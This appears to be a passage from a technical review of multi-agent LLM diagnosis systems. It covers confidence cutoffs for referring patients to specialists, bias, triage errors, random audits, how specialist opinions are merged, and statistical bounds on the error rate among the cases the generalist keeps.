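Nazzal (August 2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, measured a model's confidence when the evidence conflicts. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, was asked to judge whether patients' memory and thinking problems came from Alzheimer-type decline or from depression. The 45 invented cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each case was run with three versions of the prompt, for 135 trials. In the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time but its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall.

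The model was overconfident when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline but some of it pointed to depression. Its average confidence was 72.8%, but its accuracy was only 44.4%, or four correct answers in nine trials. Those trials came from three cases, so one odd case could explain three of the five errors. Two other results make a real bias towards depression more likely. The model got all nine trials right when conflicting evidence moderately favoured depression, and it leaned towards depression when the evidence was evenly balanced.

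An average confidence of 72.8% is just above the 0.7 cutoff, so the rule would probably keep many of these patients with the generalist. Recalibration could make this worse. In the five conditions where average confidence was between 0.68 and 0.76, the model was right in 38 of 45 trials (84%). A recalibration curve fitted to all the cases would therefore raise scores in this range, including those of patients the model misdiagnosed.

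A better remedy is to make the model list the findings that count against its diagnosis, and to refer the case if an important one remains unexplained. MedConf already labels such findings. In the *Unanimously Wrong* experiment, however, models shown evidence against their answers corrected at most about a quarter of their errors, so this remedy would catch only a minority of these patients.

A system can also ask separately whether the model needs more information, and refer the patient if it does. Nazzal's model judged this correctly in 83.7% of all trials and in seven of the nine trials where it did worst. But it was right in only a third of trials where the evidence was strong but conflicting, so this question can't replace the others.

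### Settling early on a familiar diagnosis

Some models commit to a diagnosis before they have the whole case. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave models medical cases a piece at a time and found that they lost accuracy mainly because they answered too soon, not because they couldn't diagnose the illness. Laboratory results near the start reliably prompted early answers. When models later revised their answers, they corrected up to 10.6 errors for every new one they made, so waiting for more evidence usually helped.

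It is hard to tell from an agent's confidence whether it committed to a diagnosis early. In the Dresden study, the agent sometimes settled on the same familiar but wrong diagnosis in run after run, so agreement between runs was high. A preference for familiar diagnoses also makes the referral list less effective, because the illnesses least likely to be on it are the common ones, which family doctors treat themselves.

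The remedy is to postpone the diagnosis. The system asks for x and c only after the generalist has taken the history, including the required questions. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, holding back the diagnostic question restored accuracy almost to the level models reached when they saw the whole case at once. This is direct evidence, but the experiment supplied the facts in prepared instalments. With a real patient, postponing the diagnosis won't help if the decisive fact never comes up.

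A longer interview also does not guarantee better questions. In another *DIPSY* interview, the model had correctly narrowed the possibilities by turn 5 but continued to turn 20, and many of its later questions did not help distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

### The patient's wording and sex

Patients often suggest a diagnosis themselves. Physicians reviewing model answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when someone asked about lymphoma, for example, the model discussed lymphoma without first asking about the wider symptoms. If the woman with the headache begins by saying that her migraines are back, the generalist may take its preliminary diagnosis from her. How patients speak also matters. When Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts the same and changed only how the simulated patient spoke, accuracy differed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest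 levels of education.

Reassurance from friends or family can also affect a chatbot's advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on invented cases that doctors had graded by urgency. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when the message included reassurance and in 3.3% when it didn't. Of the 32 shifts with reassurance, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. In clear-cut cases that needed prompt care, reassurance had no significant effect. Reassurance therefore seems to be a minor cause of missed patients, at least with this chatbot.

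The evidence on sex is weaker. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the advice was not urgent enough in 17.0% of responses for women and 14.3% for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026), in *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, entered four cases on three public websites, each as a man and as a woman. For a patient with chest pressure spreading down the left arm, Isabel Healthcare ranked heart attack first for the man and third for the woman, behind bacterial pneumonia and angina. For a heart attack without chest pressure, it ranked heart attack first for the woman and third for the man. The researchers ran each version only once and always entered the man first, so some of the differences may be random.

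A small change in ranking can change who is referred, because the referral rule uses only the top diagnosis. Suppose heart attack is on the list of diagnoses that are always referred and pneumonia is not. If the generalist ranks heart attack first for a man and pneumonia first for a woman with the same symptoms, the man always goes to a specialist, but the woman goes only if confidence is below the cutoff.

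One possible remedy, based on Khan and Paasche-Orlow's method, is to run a case again with the patient's sex changed, or with the patient's own theory of what is wrong and any reassurance removed, and refer it if the two versions lead to different decisions. The system would have to run each version several times to separate a real effect from random variation, which uses more computation. Different decisions are not always errors, since some diseases are more common in one sex. The method can reveal such differences, but there is no evidence yet that acting on them reduces missed escalations.

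### A correct diagnosis without a referral

A patient can need a specialist even when the generalist has named the right disease. The main evidence comes from studies of medical advice and triage (sorting patients by urgency). None of these studies tests the referral rule, with its confidence cutoff and list, so their error rates don't measure how often the rule fails to refer patients who need a specialist.

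OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said in a news release that it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (quoted in Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use such products for triage anyway. They tested ChatGPT Health that month on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring symptoms at home to going to an emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

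All 64 responses concerned only two illnesses. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. The chatbot recognised the emergency in all 128 responses in an additional test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, but it did badly when the danger lay in how the illness might develop.

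The chatbot's explanations often identified the patient's problem. It described ketoacidosis as "early" or "mild" and still advised waiting. In the asthma case, it said the patient's carbon dioxide level was an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the headline figure. For *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they gave the basic versions of the same four emergency cases to six leading models, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, which ruled out clarifying questions and required a single-letter answer, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When they reworded the cases as patients might and allowed free-text answers, the figure rose to 50%. With the new wording but single-letter answers, it was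 21%.

The free-text errors were milder than you would expect from that 50%. Every wrong answer advised same-day care, often adding that the patient should go to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scoring counted this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case had to count as an emergency.

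These objections are good reasons not to treat 52% as a general rate of missed emergencies, but they don't remove the problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing and lung disease. Of the 50 high-risk responses from each model, 8% from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1 gave advice that was not urgent enough.

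The referral list would help with ketoacidosis, because the model named the disease correctly. Asthma is more difficult because family doctors treat most of it, so listing it would cause many unnecessary referrals. The patient with asthma had used his inhaler four times with only partial relief, and his peak flow, a measure of how fast he could breathe out, was 62% of his personal best. The system would need a trigger based on those findings, which showed that he was in danger.

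A model can also miss a necessary referral because the user asks it to do a different task. Handler and colleagues describe a request to write discharge notes for a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 went along with the plan to send the child home, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of omitted care. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, and each case has ten added variants. Specialists and other physicians rated how much harm could follow from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. The latest version tests 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Their recommendations risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.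 More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

In one of these cases, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue taking it. The diagnosis is already known. GPT-5.5 stopped the next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended another infusion with precautions. A generalist agent that checked only its confidence in the diagnosis could be fully confident and keep her case instead of referring her.

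The share of omissions is partly due to the automatic grader, which often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Since a doctor had already sought a specialist's advice in every original case, NOHARM can't measure how well a model would identify the patients who need a specialist among all patients.

The remedy is to ask the model whether the patient needs a specialist, separately from asking for a diagnosis. The referral rule could use the answer as a third trigger, so that a "yes" leads to referral whatever the values of x and c. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a related instruction, which told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient must be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of urgency in 90.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88.3%. The highest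 rates in the other formats were 86.7% and 85.8%, respectively. These figures come from a single run, so the improvement is tentative.

Another model could also review the plan before the system keeps the case. Wu and colleagues found that review by a model from a different company improved plans by an average of 2.6 points more than self-review did on their combined score. The benefit depended on a strong final reviewer, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone.

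### Why kept cases need a random audit

All these remedies can fail without anyone noticing, because a case the generalist keeps gets no second opinion, and an answer that omits a necessary referral looks as complete as one that includes it. Whether the patient recovers anyway, goes to another hospital or dies at home, the system's records can show a confident diagnosis and a closed case.

Waiting for complaints badly undercounts the patients who should have been referred. Suppose a hospital's generalist agent handles 10,000 cases in a year without referring them, and 15 patients return with an illness that it missed. The hospital then reviews 200 of the 10,000 cases at random and finds that four of those patients needed a specialist. That 2% rate suggests about 200 missed referrals in the year, not 15. A larger sample would make this rough estimate more precise.

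The selection has to be random because any other method can miss the same errors the generalist misses. If reviewers look only at kept cases with confidence just above the cutoff, they will never see a bleed that the agent called migraine with a confidence of 0.98. The hospital can review a larger share of headaches than rashes, as long as every kept case has a known chance of selection and the calculation adjusts for the different rates.

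Besides reading the transcript, the hospital has to contact the patient or check later medical records. A reviewer can see from the transcript that nobody asked how fast the headache came on, but the transcript doesn't contain the answer. Reviewers should also form their own opinion before they see the agent's diagnosis and confidence, so that these don't influence them. Two reviewers are better than one, because clinicians disagree about who needs urgent care. In 15 contested answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues re-examined, the clinician's own choice of urgency fell within the official range only six times.

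The safest form of audit takes place before the patient leaves. The system sends a specialist a small random share of the cases that the generalist would have kept, and the specialist assesses them as ordinary referrals. This adds some unnecessary referrals, but it protects the selected patients and gives the hospital a record of which ones the referral rule would have missed. The hospital can also use these cases for recalibration, and a system that learns only from its usual referrals would lack them.

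Even a well-run audit will rarely catch a danger that affects one patient in several thousand. Wu and colleagues make this point about reviews of sampled cases in general, and it is one reason they built a fixed set of test cases. A hospital can do the same by regularly testing the generalist on invented patients with rare emergencies, including a woman whose headache peaked within seconds but who mentions this only if asked.

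## What the specialists add after referral

Referring a case to a specialist agent helps only if the specialist is more likely than the generalist to diagnose it correctly. The cutoff and the list determine which patients are referred, but the results for those patients depend on what happens after referral.

### The total error of the system

Let s be the share of cases kept, e_K the error rate among kept cases, and e_R the error rate among referred cases once the specialists have answered. The error rate of the whole system is then:

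> Total error = s × e_K + (1 − s) × e_R

The Dresden study gives real figures for everything except the specialists. Its agent kept 272 of 551 cases and got 3 wrong, so s is 0.494 and e_K is 0.011. It was also wrong in 49 of the 279 cases it deferred. The table adds two hypothetical teams of specialists to handle those 279 cases.

| Who diagnoses the 279 deferred cases | Wrong among kept | Wrong among deferred | Total error |
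|---|---|---|---|
| **The generalist itself** | 3 | 49 | 9.4% |
| **Specialists who get 10% wrong** | 3 | 28 | 5.6% |
| **Specialists who get 25% wrong** | 3 | 70 | 13.2% |

Referral lowers the total error only when e_R is below the generalist's own error rate on the same cases, which here is 49/279, or 17.6%. An e_R of 25% is plausible because these are the harder cases.

The generalist had already diagnosed 230 of the 279 deferred cases correctly, so specialists have many more chances to introduce errors than to correct them. The better team in the table might correct 30 of the 49 errors and introduce 9 new ones, while the worse team might correct 19 and introduce 40. A developer who counted only the corrections would think both teams helped, even though the worse team would add 21 errors overall.

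Even perfect specialists can't bring the total error below s × e_K, because they never see the kept cases. This minimum is 0.5% for the Boston cases and 3.2% for the broader VivaBench cases, where the agent kept 32.0% and got about 10% of those wrong.

### What makes an agent a specialist

The easiest way to make a specialist is with a role prompt, such as an instruction to act as a cardiologist. The prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it adds no medical knowledge, although it may bring out knowledge the model would not otherwise have used.

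MedRoute consults one specialist after another, and all its agents run on GPT-4.1-mini, so it shows how much role prompts can achieve. Vayani and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini alone and in MAM, a multi-agent system that chooses all its specialists at the start.

| Test | GPT-4.1-mini alone | MAM | MedRoute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MedQA (exam questions)** | 85.86% | 82.95% | 88.76% |
| **PubMedQA (research questions)** | 34.50% | 37.30% | 38.60% |
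| **PMC-VQA (medical images)** | 58.60% | 58.15% | 59.28% |
| **PathVQA (pathology images)** | 40.59% | 38.37% | 41.30% |
| **DeepLesion (images of lesions)** | 45.42% | 40.05% | 45.52% |

On MedQA, MedRoute got 37 more of the 1,273 questions right than the single model did. On DeepLesion, it got about five more of the 4,736 images right. This would be expected if role prompts add no knowledge, since telling a model that it is a radiologist can't teach it to recognise a lesion.

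A team of agents can also do worse than a single model. MAM scored below GPT-4.1-mini alone on four of the five tests, although Vayani and colleagues had to rebuild part of MAM from its published description, which may have lowered its scores. MedRoute scored 42.03% on MedQA when its agents ran on Medichat-Llama3-8B, a much weaker model that scored 45.68% alone.

Developers can also train the model further on medical text. In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* (Buonocore, Russo and colleagues, 2026), 37 models answered about 11,000 questions from Italian medical exams. Ten of the models had extra medical training, which gave them no clear advantage. Model size mattered most, and GPT-4o, a general model, scored highest at 91.3%.

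These results provide little evidence about narrow specialists, because Buonocore and colleagues left out models trained for a single field, such as radiology, and any model released after August 2024. They suggest that small specialised models may still be useful when a large general model directs them.

Training for one narrow task did help *MedCoRAG*, the liver-disease system. Its specialist agents run on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on examples that a much larger model wrote while playing the specialists. The system's F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most cases of each disease and raises few false alarms, was 79.1 with this training and 74.5 without it.

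MedCoRAG's agents also look up passages from 38 guidelines on liver disease and follow links in a knowledge graph. Retrieval gives an agent facts that may be missing or outdated in its base model. Removing the guidelines lowered the F1 score to 73.4, and removing both the guidelines and the graph lowered it to 67.9. Removing the discussion between agents but keeping both sources lowered it to 69.7.

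The full system scored only slightly higher than the best large general model alone, DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 77.6, so much of the benefit may come from making up for a small base model. MedCoRAG also did far worse on some serious conditions than its average suggests. It found only 16% of liver failure cases and 17% of cases of bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet or stomach, which can kill quickly. The test probably included few such patients, but a hospital would need to know these figures before referring anyone with a suspected bleed to this team.

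The clearest gains come from separate models that read images or signals. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, which combines GPT-4o with two small models trained for cardiology. One interprets heart ultrasound reports and the other electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Both output their findings as text for GPT-4o.

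The researchers tested HetMedAgent on 613 cases from a hospital. It had to predict whether a patient would be admitted with heart disease within 180 days, for what reason, and how severe the illness would be. The average AUC, which here measures how well the predictions rank patients, was:

| System | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4o alone** | 0.671 |
| **With the ECG model** | 0.734 |
| **With the ultrasound model** | 0.752 |
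| **With both models** | 0.798 |

Replacing GPT-4o with the weakest of five other general models lowered the full system's score only to 0.764, so the specialist models mattered more than the choice of generalist. MedAgents, a team of role-prompted agents, averaged 0.755 with the same ultrasound reports and ECGs, so the specialist models used the data better than role prompts did. However, the tasks were predictions about admission, not diagnoses.

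### Shared mistakes

A specialist that runs on the same base model as the generalist is likely to repeat the generalist's mistakes, because both learned from the same text. If the generalist referred a case because its five runs disagreed, consulting a role-prompted specialist is not very different from running the generalist a sixth time.

Suppose a system refers 100 cases and the generalist is wrong in 40 of them. A specialist that gets 20% of cases wrong, with errors unrelated to the generalist's, would leave 20 errors, 8 among those 40 cases and 12 among the other 60. A specialist built on the same model as the generalist might repeat 32 of the 40 mistakes and add 2 new ones, leaving 34. Referral would still help, but a specialist would appear to support the wrong diagnosis for most of the patients the generalist had misdiagnosed.

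Using models from different companies reduces this problem. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) tested teams of three doctor agents on two sets of diagnostic cases. Teams that combined o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4.5-Sonnet consistently beat teams built from one company's model. The mixed teams found correct diagnoses that the agents in a single-company team all missed. This fits the earlier finding that treatment plans improved more when a model from another company reviewed them.

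A specialist agent can't make up for patient information that was never collected. If the generalist never asked a patient how fast her headache came on, a neurology agent that reads the same transcript has no more reason than the generalist to suspect a bleed. In MedCoRAG, specialist agents that find the evidence insufficient can request more guideline passages, but not more information from the patient. A specialist agent should be able to question the patient again and ask for tests.

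### Teams compared with single models

Whole teams outperform single models in most studies, but by very different amounts. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) tested a team on 302 rare-disease cases. The best version, with four doctor agents and a supervisor all running on GPT-4, was more accurate than GPT-4 alone. It was also more accurate than self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is used, though the team produced more text. On a set of the same size, the three-agent hierarchy described earlier scored only 1.5 points higher than a single agent. In the Dresden study, adding a critic agent did not raise accuracy.

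*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used 2,400 real cases of four abdominal diseases and divided the work into gathering information, interpreting it and choosing a diagnosis. Teams generally beat single agents. But a team assembled from the best component for each step had a diagnostic accuracy of 67.7%, significantly lower than other teams, even though its information accuracy was 85.5%. Developers therefore have to test the generalist and specialists together, because their separate scores may not predict the combined result.

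More opinions don't guarantee a better diagnosis. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning*, compared three systems on 200 real cases that hospital teams had discussed. All three used the same base model, and clinicians checked the diagnoses.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| **Xiang and colleagues' system** | 183 of 200 | About 5 |
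| **MDAgents** | 174 of 200 | About 7 |
| **MedAgents** | 166 of 200 | About 17 |

The nine-case lead over MDAgents could be due to chance, but the extra calls in MedAgents showed no sign of helping. The comparison doesn't include a model working alone, so it can't show how much any of the teams gained from specialists.

Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *The Application Landscape Analysis of Multi-agent Collaboration Research in the Medical Field*, pool studies that compare teams with single models, and leave out one study at a time to see how much the result depends on each one. The pooled average can't show whether a particular referral is worthwhile, because it combines different base models, kinds of specialist, and easy and hard cases. e_R depends only on the cases a generalist refers, and none of the team comparisons above measures it after referral by a confidence cutoff.

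### Choosing the right specialist

A referral also has to reach the right specialist. KG4Diagnosis has only four to choose from, while MedRoute builds its pool from a sample of expected questions. GPT-4.1-mini suggests three to seven specialists for each question, and the system keeps those suggested most often. This covers common needs well but may leave out a specialist whom few patients need.

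MedRoute's general-practitioner agent contains a small trained network called a router. If the case includes an image, another model first describes it in words. The router converts the question, the available specialist roles and any earlier opinions into lists of numbers, then uses them to calculate a probability for each specialist.

In training, the router tries up to eight sequences of specialists per question. The training compares each sequence's reward, which depends on whether the final diagnosis was right, with the average for that question:

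> Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes sequences with a positive advantage more likely. Comparing sequences within one question keeps easy questions, which almost any specialist can answer, from dominating the training. Vayani and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor γ of 0.98 at each step. A right answer after five consultations still receives a reward of about 0.90, so training only weakly favors stopping early.

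In one example about heart scans and an ECG, the router chose a cardiologist, then a thoracic surgeon and then a haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases), and all three agreed. The haematologist's agreement adds little, since the question was about the heart and all three agents ran on the same model. Vayani and colleagues did not compare their router with a random choice of specialists, so it's unclear how much of MedRoute's gain came from choosing the right specialists and how much from asking several times.

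A router can also choose nearly the same specialists for every patient. When Xiang and colleagues gave their system four rounds of consultation instead of two, the router almost always chose general internal medicine in the first two rounds and radiology in the last two, yet the system's score for diagnostic quality hardly changed. A hospital should therefore check which specialists its router chooses for different illnesses, as well as whether the final diagnoses are right.

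### Merging the answers

KG4Diagnosis merges the specialists' confidence by taking an equal average, which can drown out the one specialist who knows the disease. Suppose the cardiology agent gives a confidence of 0.9 to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The neurology, endocrinology and rheumatology agents give it 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is:

> (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.35

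The average makes myocarditis look unlikely, even though the relevant specialist considers it very likely. The other three agents may have given low numbers only because the heart is outside their field, but those numbers still count as evidence against the diagnosis. Adding more irrelevant specialists would lower the average further.

One solution is to weight each specialist by relevance. With a weight of 0.85 for cardiology and 0.05 for each of the others, the weighted average is 0.79. MedCollab already scores hospital departments for relevance to the patient, and a developer could use such scores as weights. Another is to let an agent answer that the case is outside its field, and leave that agent out of the average.

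HetMedAgent weights its specialists by confidence and agreement. Its formula simplifies to:

> wᵢ = cᵢ(1 − δᵢ) / Σ cⱼ(1 − δⱼ)

Here cᵢ is specialist i's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, and δᵢ measures how much its finding differs in meaning from the other specialists' findings. The system writes each weight next to its finding in the prompt rather than averaging the findings, and GPT-4o makes the decision. These weights raised the average AUC by about 0.02 over equal weights.

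That gain must have come from the confidence scores. With only two specialists, each differs from the other by the same amount, so the two values of δ are equal and cancel out of the formula. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether weighting by agreement helps.

With more specialists, this weighting could bring back the problem with the equal average. Suppose four specialists are equally confident. Three report in identical words that they found nothing wrong, while the cardiologist reports myocarditis, which the system gives a similarity of 0 to the other reports. The cardiologist's δ is then 0.5 and the others' is about 0.17, so the cardiologist gets a weight of 17%, less than the 25% from an equal average. Disagreement is a good reason to look at a case again, but it hardly justifies giving less weight to the only specialist in the relevant field.

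Other systems use a language model to merge the specialists' opinions. MedRoute's moderator agent summarises the opinions and gives a final answer, and MedCoRAG's generalist agent weighs the specialists' arguments. One well-supported opinion can then prevail over several weak ones, but the result depends on another model's judgement, and that model may make the same mistakes as the specialists.

### Escalation through several tiers

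Some systems have more than one level of referral. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with up to three tiers of agents, for initial assessment, specialised review and expert consultation. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and a yes-or-no escalation flag. Escalation has no numerical cutoff. Either one agent's flag or a joint decision by the agents in a tier is enough to propose sending the case to a higher tier.

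The next tier can refuse an escalated case and send it back with comments. The second tier accepted 85.0% of escalations from the first, and the third accepted 70.1% of those from the second. Refusals prevent some unnecessary referrals, but they also create a new way to miss a patient, since the lower tier may have been right to escalate. A hospital that uses this design should include refused cases in its random audits.

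Kim and colleagues call it counterintuitive that the system often reported high confidence when it requested human review. This is less surprising given that the number measures confidence in the risk rating, not in a diagnosis. An agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger should ask for help. If a developer used this number as c in the referral rule, the system could keep those patients instead of referring them.

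Kim and colleagues also varied which tier had the strongest models. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above it was nearly as safe as using the strongest everywhere, and safer than putting the weaker ones first. This result goes against the usual plan of pairing a cheap generalist with powerful specialists. It fits the formula for total error, since a strong specialist can lower e_R but can't correct mistakes in cases that a weak generalist keeps.

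Removing the first tier also reduced safety more than removing either of the others. That comparison is less informative because the first tier had three agents and the third had only one. The test used harmful or unethical requests, so it measured whether the agents responded safely, not whether they diagnosed patients correctly. The advice to put the best model first is plausible for diagnosis but still needs a direct test.

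### Referral to an agent or to a human

A specialist agent is fast, cheap and available at any hour. HetMedAgent takes about 27 seconds per case, at an estimated cost of one cent for the general model. A doctor takes longer and may have a queue, but can examine the patient and start treatment. Doctors also make mistakes, but they should be less likely than a second copy of the same model to repeat the generalist's.

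There is little evidence on how much referral to humans adds. In Kim and colleagues' study, six doctors reviewed 20 triage scenarios. The agents alone chose the expected answer in 8 (40%). The doctors' feedback corrected four answers and made no correct answer wrong, which raised the total to 12 (60%). The doctors alone averaged 51.8%, so the combination did better than either. But the gain was only four scenarios, and the questions were ethical choices about who should receive care, where the expected answer depended on which values the test specified.

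HetMedAgent passes a case to a clinician when its uncertainty is above 0.5. The uncertainty is the average of three numbers:

- 1 minus the highest confidence among the specialists
- the specialists' average disagreement, δ
- 1 minus the average similarity between successive steps of the system's reasoning

The rule sent 114 of the 613 cases, or 18.6%, to a clinician, and the system's predictions were more accurate on the cases it kept. But one confident specialist can make a review very unlikely. For example, if the highest confidence is 0.9 and the disagreement is 0.28, about the average in the tests, the third number would have to exceed 1.12 to trigger a review, and it reaches 1 only when successive steps have nothing in common. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule ignores how serious the illness may be.

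HetMedAgent can adjust its threshold as clinicians review cases, raising it by 0.001 when they accept the system's decision and lowering it by 0.001 when they change the decision. The threshold therefore stops drifting when clinicians change about half of the decisions they review, which gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed error. If a missed error is 50 times as bad, the downward step should be 50 times as large as the upward one, and the threshold would settle where clinicians change about 2% of the decisions they review.

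The experiment simulated the clinicians with the recorded outcomes, so the simulated reviewers were never wrong. It shows that the system can select harder cases for review, but not how often real doctors would correct the system's answers. Those answers might also sway real doctors, which is why Kim and colleagues had doctors record their own decisions before seeing the system's answer.

A hospital can refer cases to both specialist agents and doctors. Most referred cases could go first to a specialist agent built on a different company's model, then to a doctor if the specialist agent disagrees with the generalist or finds that important information is missing. Patients who may need urgent treatment should go straight to a doctor.

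## Bounding the error among kept cases

A hospital can use the cutoff τ alone to bound the share of kept cases that the generalist agent gets wrong, but only if the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated. A diagnosis with calibrated confidence c is wrong with probability 1 − c, and every kept case has a confidence of at least τ, so on average at most 1 − τ of the kept cases are wrong. With a cutoff of 0.7, at most 30% would be wrong on average. The real share is usually lower, because most kept cases lie above the cutoff. If half of them had a confidence of 0.95 and half 0.75, about 15% would be wrong.

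Without calibration, the cutoff promises nothing. As the MedMCQA results showed, a model can often be wrong even when all its runs agree.

The hospital cannot tell from either statement which diseases the errors involve. If 50 of 1,000 kept diagnoses are wrong, the errors could be 50 colds mistaken for flu or 50 brain bleeds mistaken for migraine.

### An upper limit from test cases

A developer can limit the error rate without assuming calibration by testing the system on cases with known diagnoses. The developer fixes the cutoff, runs the system, and counts the kept cases, m, and the wrong diagnoses among them, k. The observed rate k/m may be low by luck, so the next step is to find the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. The standard method, the Clopper–Pearson limit, solves this equation for b:

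> Σ (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate were b. The developer chooses δ, the accepted chance that the limit is too low, usually 0.05 for a 95% limit.

The Dresden agent made 3 errors in 272 kept cases, an observed rate of 1.1%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.8%, because if the true rate were 2.8%, only about one test in twenty would produce three or fewer errors. The method gives a limit at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, so the 95% is not a probability for any one patient.

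The calculation uses confidence only to decide which cases to keep, so the limit is valid however badly calibrated the score is. A poor score lets through more errors, which raises the limit. But the test cases must be independent draws from the population the system will serve, and the system must stay the same. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the Dresden agent with three other language models on 546 emergency admissions, which included five extra diseases. At the same cutoff of 0.90, between 1.6% and 4.0% of the kept diagnoses were wrong, depending on the model, so the 2.8% limit did not hold for all of these versions.

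Test results are not independent if the developer counts several runs of one case, or several visits by one patient, as separate tests. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) used a pool with an average of 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 1,000 such answers carry about as much information as 370 independent ones, so a limit calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be too low.

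Some patients move away or go to another hospital, so their true diagnoses never become known. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, face a similar problem in selecting cancer patients who are unlikely to suffer a bad outcome within a set time. They give an observed bad outcome more weight if similar patients often dropped out of follow-up. This weighting makes the guarantee approximate, since it depends on a model of who drops out, but it is better than counting every untraceable patient as a success.

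### Choosing the cutoff on the same cases

The 2.8% limit assumes that the researchers fixed the cutoff before they looked at the errors. A developer who tries many cutoffs and keeps the best-looking one will tend to pick a cutoff that was lucky on those cases.

Suppose a cutoff keeps 59 test cases and its true error rate is 5%. It has about a 5% chance of making no errors on those cases, which would wrongly put the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate below 5%. If the developer tested ten such cutoffs on separate sets of cases, the chance that at least one would pass in this way is about 40%. The chance is lower if the cutoffs are tested on the same cases, because they tend to pass or fail together, but it can still be well above 5%. Sesia and Svetnik therefore say that limits for single cutoffs offer no guarantee for a cutoff chosen from several because it passed.

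Many developers skip the confidence limit and pick the cutoff that keeps the most cases while the observed error rate stays within the target. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this practice on simulated data with 200 labelled cases and a 5% target. The error rate on new cases exceeded the target in 49–73% of trials. With Clopper–Pearson limits corrected for the search over cutoffs, the error rate never exceeded the target, but with so few labelled cases the system could keep fewer than 1% of cases, too few to be useful.

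The simplest remedy is to choose the cutoff on one half of the cases and calculate the limit on the other half. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents an algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), that uses all the cases for both. The developer sets a target error rate and a δ, and the algorithm sorts the m labelled cases by confidence. It starts with a cutoff near the middle of the list and calculates the limit for the cases above it. If the limit is below the target, it tries a lower cutoff to keep more cases. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search tests only about log₂(m) cutoffs.

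To correct for these repeated tries, SGR divides δ by the number of cutoffs it will test. Each limit then has a smaller chance of being too low, and the chances add up to no more than δ. For the 551 Dresden cases, the search would take ten steps, so each limit would use a δ of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The table shows how this changes the limit for the same result of 3 errors in 272.

| How the developer chose the cutoff | δ for each cutoff | Limit on the error rate |
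|---|---|---|
| **Fixed in advance** | 0.05 | 2.8% |
| **Search over 10 cutoffs, as in SGR** | 0.005 | 4.0% |
| **Free choice among 551 cutoffs** | 0.00009 | 5.8% |

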